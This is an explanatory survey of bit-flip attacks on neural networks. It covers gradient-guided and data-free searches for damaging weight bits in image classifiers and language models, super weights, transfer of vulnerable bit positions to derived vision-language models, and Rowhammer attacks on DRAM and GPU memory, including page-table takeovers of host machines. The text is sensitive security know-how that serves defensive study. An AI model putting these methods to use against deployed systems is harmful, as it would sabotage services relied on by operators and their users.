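The vulnerable share is close to half because of ReLU. A positive weight that becomes enormous produces an enormous positive sum, which ReLU passes on, while a negative one usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero. Hong and colleagues checked this by training one of the MNIST networks with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, and the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. When they used a version of ReLU that caps its output at 6, the share fell to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy. Both results suggest that the damage spreads through the network as abnormally large values.

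Doubling the width of the layers barely changed the share of vulnerable parameters, but quantization greatly reduced it. In an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, no parameter was vulnerable to a single bit flip.

### Searching for the right bits in a quantized model

An attacker on a quantized model has to combine several flips and choose them well. The usual guide is the gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and the gradient g of a weight tells how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. For a small change Δw in the weight,

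change in loss ≈ g × Δw.

Suppose the weight stored as 5 with a step size of 0.01 has a gradient of −2. Flipping its top bit lowers the weight by 1.28, so the estimated change in loss is (−2) × (−1.28) = 2.56. Flipping the next bit, worth 64, raises the weight by 0.64 and gives an estimate of −1.28, so this flip should improve the network. A damaging flip therefore needs a sensitive weight, a high bit, and a bit value that lets the weight move in the direction that increases the loss.

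One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients of all weights at once. But gradients reliably estimate the effect of only small changes, and flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by half its range. The estimate also assumes the other weights stay fixed, although two flips together can do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, dealt with both problems by using the gradient only to shortlist bits. Their progressive bit search takes the most promising bit in each layer, flips it, measures the actual loss on a small sample of inputs, and restores the bit. It then flips the bit that raised the loss most, recomputes the gradients, and repeats. Each round requires one trial per layer rather than one for each of the network's millions of bits.

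The table gives results for 8-bit networks on ImageNet. Rakin and colleagues counted an attack as complete when accuracy fell below 0.2%. Random guessing would score 0.1%. The number of flips is the median of five trials.

| Network | Bits of weight storage | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.50% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.13% | 11 |
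| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.84% | 11 |

By comparison, 100 random flips in the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. With floating-point weights, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make ResNet-18 malfunction, so no search was needed.

On CIFAR-10, most attacks on four smaller ResNets needed fewer than 20 bit flips, although one needed 50. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference. A likely reason is that flipping the top bit moves a weight by about half its range at any of these widths.

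Rakin and colleagues also tested whether errors grow as they pass through the network. They attacked a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, restricting the search to one layer. Twenty bit flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, about what guessing would score, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. In ResNets, the search spread its flips more evenly across the layers. Rakin and colleagues connect this with the shortcuts in those networks, and they caution that error growth from layer to layer may be too simple to explain every architecture.

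### Large weights in early layers

Progressive bit search has to run the model many times on suitable inputs. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, studied an attacker who can read and rewrite the stored weights but has no data and never runs the model. Their method flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the first ten layers.

The argument for large weights starts from a limit of the gradient estimate. Training tends to stop where the average gradient is close to zero, so g × Δw predicts almost no harm from any change. The next term of the expansion then matters most:

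change in loss ≈ ½ × H × (Δw)²,

where H is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends upward as the weight moves away from its trained value. A sign flip changes w by −2w, which makes the estimate 2Hw². If the curvature is similar across a layer, flipping a weight three times as large does nine times the harm. Researchers have used the same expansion since 1989 to decide which weights they can safely prune, and Galil and colleagues apply it in reverse. It is still an approximation for small changes, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

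The experiments show that size alone is a poor guide to which weights to flip if the largest ones are not in the early layers. Most of the networks tested had their largest weights there, but ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, has them in the late layers. Galil and colleagues report that flipping the two largest weights in the whole network removed only 0.15% of its original accuracy, while flipping the two largest in the first ten layers removed 99.6%.

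Early kernels in an image classifier often detect edges, and changing the sign of a single weight can make one respond where there is no edge. A classic edge detector has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in its middle row, and −1, −2, −1 in its bottom row. On an evenly lit surface of brightness 1, the output is 4 − 4 = 0, so the kernel responds only where the brightness changes. Flipping the sign of the 2 in the top row changes the output on the same surface to −4. The kernel now responds to plain brightness throughout the image, and this error feeds into every later layer.

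A second flip in the same kernel can undo part of the damage. If the −2 in the bottom row also changes sign, the output on the even surface returns to zero. Galil and colleagues saw the same effect in MobileNetV3-Large, a classifier for phones, which lost 81% of its accuracy after two flips. A third flip in a kernel they had already attacked reduced the loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%. Their method therefore allows only one flip per kernel.

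In tests on 48 ImageNet classifiers, 42 lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten targeted flips, and larger networks were not consistently safer. Random sign flips did far less damage. Many of the networks withstood even 100,000 of them, although 16 especially sensitive ones lost at least half their accuracy.

### One pass on random inputs

ResNet-50 resisted the basic method. Two flips cost it 6.6% of its accuracy and ten flips 51.9%. Galil and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who can run the model once, forward and backward, on a random input such as an image of pure noise. The attacker adds up the model's outputs and computes the gradient g of that sum for every weight. Each weight then gets the score

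|w| + |g × w + ½ × g² × w²|,

in which g² serves as a rough substitute for the curvature. The score favours weights that are both large and influential, and it needs no real images because it measures only how strongly the outputs depend on each weight.

With this score, one sign flip removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy, and two flips removed 99.8%, lowering it from 80.4% to about 0.2%. The extra pass made the attack weaker on one version of EfficientNetV2, where ten flips removed 12.8% of the accuracy with the pass and 90.7% without it. An attacker with no test data could not tell in advance which variant would work better on a given model.

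Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. For ResNet-50 without the extra pass, one table gives a loss of 99.7% after eight flips and another gives 40.8%. The paper also presents largely the same comparison with earlier attacks twice, once for 8-bit models and once for full-precision ones, so it is unclear how well the method works on quantized weights. The main result doesn't depend on these entries, since a few sign flips ruined dozens of other networks.

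Galil and colleagues exploited sign flips in ImageNet networks, although Hong and colleagues had concluded that a sign flip cannot cause severe damage, because it changes a typical weight by at most 2. Hong and colleagues tested only the top exponent bit in ImageNet networks, so they would not have found these sign flips.

In a comparison of 11 networks by Galil and colleagues, sign flips had done clearly more damage after ten flips in six networks, and exponent flips in four. This only weakly supports their claim that sign flips are usually more destructive than exponent flips in image models. The choice of weights may also have favoured sign flips, because a method that picks the largest weights will find more weights of 2 or above than a random choice would. In those weights the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight to almost nothing.

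### Detection, segmentation and language

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. A segmentation model also marks which pixels belong to each object. Both usually build on an image classifier, the backbone, whose intermediate values feed the parts that draw boxes and outlines. Galil and colleagues flipped sign bits only in the backbone and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately a model names and locates objects.

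| Model | Score for | Before | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | boxes | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | outlines | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | boxes | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | outlines | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv8-seg | boxes | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8-seg | outlines | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

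The outline scores for YOLOv8-seg are not very informative, because the intact model scored only 0.05. In one example picture, Mask R-CNN still traced a dog accurately after one flip but mislabeled it. YOLOv8-seg no longer detected the dog and instead detected a bird on the dog's tail.

The same approach worked on language models, without the rule of one flip per kernel. Before the attack, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered 78% of 50 mathematics questions correctly. Two sign flips, chosen by weight size alone from the model's first five blocks of layers, reduced this to 0%, and the model's output became one repeated sentence. With only 50 questions, the true accuracy after the attack could be a few percent.

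This model is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a large number of small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token (a word or part of a word). The two flips were in different experts, which most tokens never pass through. Galil and colleagues suggest that the altered experts corrupt the model's internal representation of some tokens, and that attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones, then spreads the corruption to the rest. They found support for this when they flipped an exponent bit in an expert that processed only about 4% of the tokens in one example. The expert was active while the model read the question but did not process the first tokens of the answer, and even those were gibberish.

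Two smaller models needed more flips. Qwen3-4B fell from 86% to 0% after 14 sign flips, chosen by weight size from all its layers, and Nemotron Nano 8B fell from 94% to 0% after 32 in its first five blocks. With the extra pass on random tokens, Nemotron Nano needed only 17. Random sign flips did much less damage, and Nemotron Nano still scored 92% after 100 of them. Exponent flips did the most damage. One well-chosen exponent flip brought each of the three models to 0%, and a single random flip of a top exponent bit left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6%.

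Galil and colleagues also report that sign flips made BERT and two related text classifiers lose between 70% and 83% of their accuracy, averaged over attacks of 10 to 100 flips. The tasks have only two possible answers, so a scrambled model should be right about half the time. The reported losses imply that the attacked models were right only about 15% to 30% of the time, and the paper does not explain why.

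### What the attacker needs

The researchers made nearly all the flips in these experiments in software, by changing a model's weights on their own computers. Hong and colleagues also simulated Rowhammer, using a database of flips recorded on 12 memory setups. Their simulated attacker could not control where the flips landed in the memory of a program running VGG-16. The attacker damaged the model in 24 of 25 runs on one setup and in one of 25 on another, with an average of 15.6 runs per setup.

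Progressive bit search requires the weights, their gradients and some sample inputs, while the basic method of Galil and colleagues requires only the weights. An attacker can damage a floating-point model without even knowing its weights. Hong and colleagues calculate that flipping the top exponent bit of a random parameter in VGG-16 has a 42% chance of causing serious damage, while flipping a random bit has about a 1.3% chance.

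Companies often build a model by taking a public one and retraining only its last layers, so an attacker can get much of the information he lacks from the public model. Hong and colleagues tested this with models retrained to recognise traffic signs and flowers. All the vulnerable parameters they found in the unchanged layers of the public model were also vulnerable in the retrained one.

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker can flip any bit. In real memory, only the weak cells flip, each in a particular direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) adapted the search to this limit by skipping every bit for which the memory had no suitable cell. The resulting list of bits can be longer than it would be without the limit, and it works only on that machine.

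Abumandour and colleagues add that a list of chosen bits goes out of date when the owner continues to train the model. Their own attack needs no list. It can use a flip anywhere in the small high-precision parts of a quantized model, and the attacker needs to know the architecture but not the weights. They simulated the attack on ten models, including four language models, with every flip landing in those parts. On each model, at least 81.5% of runs reduced accuracy to chance, and these runs typically needed no more than 24 flips. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives little protection against an attacker who only wants to break a model, but an attacker who wants to change selected answers and leave the rest correct would still need to know the weights.

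## Bit flips in large language models

ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, while a mid-sized language model has 8 billion. So many weights contribute to each answer that an error in nearly any one of them is unlikely to matter. However, researchers have found, in models with up to 14 billion weights, single bits that reduce accuracy to zero when flipped.

Many of these studies measure damage by perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

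perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, the intact 7-billion-weight models discussed here score between about 5 and 10. A model that gave every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would score 32,000.

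### One weight in billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its mean accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Some of those tests are multiple choice, so a broken model still gets some answers right by chance. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered mean accuracy by less than one point. Yu and colleagues call a weight with such a large effect a super weight.

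Its influence comes from its position. Each feed-forward block expands the list of numbers that represents a token and then shrinks it again with a matrix called the down projection. Output j of that matrix is

y_j = W_j1 x₁ + W_j2 x₂ + … + W_jn x_n.

At the super weight, both the weight and the input it multiplies are unusually large, so their product outweighs the rest of the sum. Skip connections then carry this value through the rest of the model, at the same position and size for any prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the value shrank by 75%. Restoring the value by hand, with the weight still removed, recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

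Without its super weight, the model is more likely to predict words that carry little meaning. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

A single bit flip can nearly zero a weight. In BF16, flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a weight of ordinary size divides it by 2⁶⁴. For most weights, this does as little harm as pruning them, but doing it to a super weight should ruin the model.

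Most models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the weights at the published positions to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model's answer to each question is the choice to which it assigns the highest probability, and a model can keep some ability to pick the right choice after it can no longer write a sentence.

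Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights of greatest magnitude in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. However, Yu and colleagues had already found that very large weights are often unimportant, so this search may have missed the critical ones.

The critical positions do not seem to depend on what users type. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest values for all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried. An attacker could therefore look for candidates without knowing the model's future inputs.

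Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a very small number of pivotal experts in many open mixture-of-experts models. Such models might otherwise be sturdier, because each token passes through only a few of their subnetworks. For a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) ran a small test for single critical weights in several of these models and found them only in Qwen3-MoE, in the same three experts that Su, Li and colleagues had identified. Galil and colleagues disabled a Qwen3-MoE model with two sign flips. Wesel suspects that the way Qwen3 spreads work across experts during training lets them specialise more, but has not tested this. Wesel also searched only down projections, so the other models may have critical weights elsewhere.

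### Outlier channels and shared scale factors

A flip does more damage if the altered weight multiplies a large input. Changing a weight by ΔW changes the layer's output by x × ΔW, where x is the input. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, most inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but one reaches about 6. The same flip causes an error about 30 times as large there as it would at an input of 0.2. Each input position is called a channel, and one with such extreme values is called an outlier channel.

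Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, propose a defence that spreads out the influence of these channels. To motivate the defence, they traced one catastrophic bit in each of three models with 8-bit weights. Flipping the bit raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.18 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6.13 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. The last figure exceeds the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the damaged model did worse than one that considers all tokens equally likely. In the two larger models, the altered weight multiplied the most extreme channel of its layer. In OPT-125M, it multiplied the second most extreme of 768. Three cases are too few to show that all such bits are on outlier channels, but these channels are an obvious place to look because an error in a weight has more effect when the weight multiplies a larger value.

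Quantization also lets a single bit flip make any ordinary weight about as large in magnitude as the largest weight in its matrix. A common rule sets the step size of a matrix to its largest weight divided by 127, so one exceptionally large weight widens the range for the whole matrix. Suppose the largest weight is 2 and an ordinary one is 0.02. The step size is then about 0.016, and the software stores the ordinary weight as 1. Flipping the top bit of this stored value turns it into −127, which represents a weight of about −2.

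An attacker can also flip bits in the step size, or scale factor. In Liu and Chen's models, each row of a weight matrix has its own 32-bit scale, so one flip can rescale a whole row of, for example, 4,096 weights. Liu and Chen did not flip bits in the scales, but they cite other work in which protecting the critical bits of individual weights did not stop attacks on the scales.

### Searching for one bit

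*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) searches for single bit flips that ruin a model while keeping the altered weight within the normal range of its layer, where a check for extreme values would not detect it. The search scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that a permitted flip could make. It then tests the 100 highest-scoring candidates one at a time on 100 questions.

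The search can skip almost all weights. No permitted change to a weight is larger than the range of its layer, so if a weight's gradient times that range is too small to reach the top 100, every weight in the layer with a smaller gradient can be skipped too. For Qwen3-14B, the search scored only 15,569 of 14.8 billion weights. Having more weights gives a model little protection, since this search took about 18 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 12 minutes for a model an eighth of the size.

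The table shows results on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. "Critical bits" are those among the 100 candidates where flipping that bit alone could push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | BF16: before | BF16: after one flip | Critical bits in BF16 | INT8: before | INT8: after | Flips in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 0% | 53 | 48% | 0% | 1 |
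| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 0% | 15 | 71% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 8 | 63% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 0% | 38 | 67% | 5% | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 0% | 52 | 69% | 0% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 0% | 22 | 64% | 4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% | 40 | 79% | 8% | 1 |

A score of 0% almost certainly means that the model no longer answered with one of the four letters, since guessing at random would get about a quarter right. The number of critical bits does not fall as models grow.

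For the INT8 columns, the search could flip only the 8-bit weights. Across MMLU and a film-review sentiment test, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. When the search could also flip bits in the few parts of these models that stay in BF16, such as the normalization parameters, one flip was always enough. This agrees with Abumandour and colleagues' finding about the high-precision parts of quantized networks.

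Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan report the best of three runs, and they chose the most damaging bit using the same 100 questions on which they measured the damage. This selection exaggerates the effect somewhat, but it cannot explain a fall from 77% to zero. The bits they found with MMLU also lowered scores on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 62% to 0% on arithmetic word problems and from 83% to 41% on easy science questions.

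In Llama3.1-8B, many of the critical bits were in the second layer's down projection, the same kind of matrix in which Yu and colleagues found super weights. When Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan excluded that matrix from the search, they still found 18 critical bits, most of them in the first layer's down projection. Protecting only the most vulnerable matrix would therefore add little security.

Which bits an attacker flips matters far more than how many. In an earlier attack that *SBFA* uses for comparison, Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy on the sentiment test after 500 sign flips. The same model's accuracy fell to zero after one flip selected by *SBFA*'s search.

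Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, also report that a single flip can reduce a model's accuracy to zero, in one case from 73.5%. They studied Qwen and DeepSeek models in the .gguf format, which stores a whole quantized model in one file. Flips in the file's header or metadata stopped the model from working, which an operator would notice at once. Flips in the weights left it running but impaired. Flipping the most damaging group of selected bits left a mean accuracy of 5.2%, compared with 57.3% for random bits.

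These averages are less trustworthy than those in *SBFA*. The description of the experiment mentions flips in units of 500 bits, so it is unclear whether the averages are for single flips. The paper is also inconsistent about which part of the model is most sensitive, since the text attributes most of the lost reasoning ability to the output layer and the main table lists the same figure under the feed-forward layers.

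Some papers describe attacks on a model's safety training instead of its accuracy. The review of earlier work in *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) indicates that a few bit flips can be enough to weaken that training. The paper's own attack changes selected answers and largely preserves the others.

### Random flips and rare collapses

The best evidence that larger models tolerate bit flips better comes from Yan and colleagues. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8%, while one with 70 billion still had 58.4%. But 5,000 flips amount to one for every 300,000 weights in the small model and one for every 14 million in the large one. A larger model also takes up more memory, so it will have more flips if faults affect a fixed share of all bits.

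Liu and Chen flipped each bit of the 8-bit weights with a fixed probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, repeated this with many random seeds, and counted a run as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100. The number of flips for OPT-125M in the table is an estimate based on the model's size.

| Model | Flips per run | Runs | Failures | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 500 | 26 (5.2%) | 6,442 |
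| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 1,000 | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 1,000 | 3.4% | 32,500 |

Most of the runs on OPT-125M stayed close to normal perplexity, even though about one weight in 400 was wrong. Redundancy protects these models against most faults, but not against flips in the few bits that can make a model fail. A model's size is a poor guide to how many of these bits it has. Qwen2.5-7B failed 17 times as often as its smaller relative, while the two Llama models each failed once in 1,000 runs.

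A rough estimate of the number of dangerous bits assumes that K bits can each ruin the model alone and that nothing else causes a failure. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance of a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or about Kp when Kp is small. For Qwen2.5-7B, a failure rate of 3.4% gives a K of about 115, out of some 52 billion bits, so one random flip would have about a one in 450 million chance of ruining the model. The assumption is only partly tested, since Liu and Chen isolated single bits that caused failure in selected runs, not in every failed one.

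Accidental faults in functioning memory produce nowhere near 15 million wrong bits in one model, so they should seldom cause a collapse. An attacker who can choose the bits needs far fewer flips. When Liu and Chen used progressive bit search instead of random flips, between 2 and 18 flips pushed each of eight models past a perplexity of 100.

Rare collapses also make testing misleading. Someone who ran 20 trials on OPT-125M at this error rate would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures, and could wrongly conclude that the model tolerates such faults. Average performance is little better as a guide, because it combines many nearly normal results with a few collapses. In a large fleet, faults could go unnoticed in almost every copy of a model while one copy gave all its users gibberish until someone reloaded the weights.

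### The same bits in derived models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model, called the backbone, adding a component that converts images into input it can process, and training the combination further. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested whether bit flips that damage a public language model also damage the vision-language models built on it.

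The researchers applied five search methods to three language models and took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each search. They then flipped these bits one at a time, first in the language model and then at the same positions in three vision-language models derived from it, without searching again. They measured the relative accuracy drop, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the flip. A fall from 60% to 30% is a relative drop of 50%.

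The table covers the two most damaging methods. It gives the number of bits, out of 64, that caused a relative drop of at least 50%. A range means the three derived models differed.

| Language model | Search method | In the language model | In the derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B | Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | AttentionBreaker | 62 | 62–63 |
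| Mistral-7B | Progressive bit search | 44 | 33–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AttentionBreaker | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Progressive bit search | 3 | 5–6 |

Differences between the tests probably explain why the derived models appear far more fragile than Llama-2-7B in the first row. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1% on four-choice questions, so even a fall to the 25% expected from guessing is a relative drop of only 47%. The vision-language models answered open questions, where guessing is almost never right. Perplexity results support this explanation, because 61 of the same 64 bit flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 1,000.

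The results for Gemma fit those in *SBFA*, where Gemma3-12B was the only model that no single flip in an 8-bit weight could break on MMLU. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in outlier channels may explain Gemma's resistance, but they have not tested this.

They also examined how the damage varied across inputs. For 53 of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits, the damaged Llama-2-7B gave the same output to more than half of the questions, most often a line break or nothing. In the vision-language models built on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, between 53 and 62 of the bits had this effect. An operator could detect such a failure by watching for repeated answers, but this would not catch every harmful flip. At least 31 of the bits that progressive bit search selected in Mistral-7B halved its accuracy without making any one output dominate. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 bits made one answer dominate,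 usually "A", but reduced accuracy by less than a tenth.

Transfer works because a derived model inherits the layout of its backbone. Each matrix keeps its name and shape, and each weight keeps its position, even if further training changes its value. The sensitive positions also seem to survive that training. Yu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, have super weights at the same coordinates as the models they came from. Hong and colleagues had earlier found the same in image classifiers whose owners retrained only the last layers.

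Anyone can download an open-weight model and search it for vulnerable positions on their own computer for as long as they like. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiments needed to know only which backbone the derived model used, and never saw that model's weights, gradients or answers. A company that keeps its finished model secret may therefore still reveal that model's most vulnerable positions by naming the public model it started from.

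Wang and colleagues, however, flipped the bits in software. An attacker who knows a weight's position in its matrix would still have to find where the target machine stores it in the memory chip and make that particular cell flip. The owner could also reorder the hidden neurons before deployment, which none of these studies tried. Reordering would move many of the known positions without changing the model's outputs.

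## Flipping bits in real memory chips

An attacker who knows which bit of a model to flip still needs a way to change the memory cell that holds it. Rowhammer lets an ordinary program change cells it has no permission to write to. But it works only on weak cells, and it often also flips bits the attacker wants to leave unchanged.

### How repeated access flips a bit

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory system has to refresh every row of cells regularly, typically every 64 milliseconds in an ordinary computer's main memory. To read a cell, the chip opens its whole row, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby loses so much charge that the chip misreads its value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value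 back at full strength, and the error stays until something overwrites the cell.

Newer chips tend to need less hammering. Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which the number of times a row had to be opened to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power relative.

Some memory cells hold charge to represent a 1, and others hold charge to represent a 0. Hammering drains charge, so a weak cell of the first kind can flip only from 1 to 0, and a weak cell of the second kind only from 0 to 1. To make a floating-point weight enormous, an attacker must flip its top exponent bit from 0 to 1, which requires a weak cell of the second kind holding that bit.

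Small differences in manufacturing determine which cells are weak, so each chip has its own pattern. In *ROBBIN*, a paper on planting backdoors with Rowhammer, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of pages containing bits they could flip in three DDR4 modules from different makers. A page is the unit of memory an operating system hands out, here 4,096 bytes. The share was 7.1% in the SK Hynix module, 36.7% in the Micron module and 60.9% in the Samsung module. Brief hammering flipped different bits from one attempt to the next, but after about 500 refresh periods the number of flips in a memory row became stable and repeatable.

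This repeatability lets an attacker map a particular chip's weak cells in advance, using memory allocated to their own program. Before hammering, the attacker also needs some influence over where the victim's data go, so that the model's weights land on the right cells.

To prevent such flips, memory makers have included target row refresh in their chips since DDR4. It looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

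### From main memory to graphics cards

DeepHammer, published in 2020 by Yao, Rakin and Fan, was an early demonstration of the whole attack on ordinary main memory. They hammered the memory of a computer running quantized classifiers and reduced the networks' accuracy to about that of guessing.

Large models mostly run from a graphics card's own memory, which is harder to hammer. GDDR6, the type on many such cards, is refreshed more often than main memory, and each access from the GPU takes about four times as long as one from an ordinary processor. Lin and colleagues nevertheless produced flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They hammered four banks, which are separate sections of a memory chip, and found eight flips.

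They tried four of the eight bit flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one could reduce the accuracy of each network to 0.12% or less. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip. The other two hit fraction bits and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the eight matched the position of the top exponent bit in a 32-bit weight, so models in that format were not seriously damaged, although they are just as fragile in simulations.

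The attacker in these tests could not choose which weight to change. Lin and colleagues shifted the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, made 50 attempts per model in about half an hour, and reported the worst result. With one of the two harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to remove, on average, more than 99% of the original accuracy. This fits Hong and colleagues' estimate that each flip has a 42% chance of causing serious damage. At that rate, the chance that none of eight flips causes serious damage is 0.58⁸, or 1.3%.

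The attack needed a shared card with ECC off, the default setting on cards of this kind. It also needed the victim's software to use a memory manager that immediately reused freed memory, which let the attacker steer the weights onto a weak cell. When Lin and colleagues switched ECC on, it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. In 2025, TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA had advised owners to make sure ECC was on.

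### From weights to page tables

Three more attacks on NVIDIA cards, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in April 2026. They targeted page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and keeps one program out of another's data. If a bit flip changes where an entry points, the attacker's program can reach memory that doesn't belong to it, and once it can edit the table itself, it can reach all the memory.

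These attacks can also compromise the computer that hosts the card. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, relays a report that two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave full control of the host's memory and so of the whole machine. They did so only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's main memory a device can access, and many systems leave it off by default. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on.

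An attacker with this kind of access can write any value to any weight, so he no longer needs the weights he targets to be stored in weak memory cells. The resistance of 8-bit models to single random flips doesn't protect them from this attack.

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published GPUThor, which hammers several times as intensely as the earlier GPU attacks. They tested it on four workstation cards and compared its flip counts with those in the earlier papers. All the figures in the table are for memory with ECC off.

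| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

The best-known attack on DDR4 main memory has produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so graphics memory no longer looks much safer.

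Some of the differences in the table come from the cards, not the attacks. When Lin and colleagues ran the older GPUHammer method on their own cards, they found 22 flips in four banks of an A6000 and 658 in four banks of an A5000. GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000. More flips also shorten the wait for a useful one. Taking over the host through the A6000's page tables took 21.9 hours with the older method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

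### What error correction can repair

The usual ECC corrects one wrong bit and detects two. A very small code with the same limits stores a single bit as four copies, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result, 0001, is one flip from 0000 and three from 1111, so the decoder can restore 0000. After two flips, 0011 is equally far from both, and the decoder can only report an error. After three flips, 0111 is one flip from 1111, so the decoder treats this as a single error, flips the remaining 0, and returns the wrong value as a successful correction.

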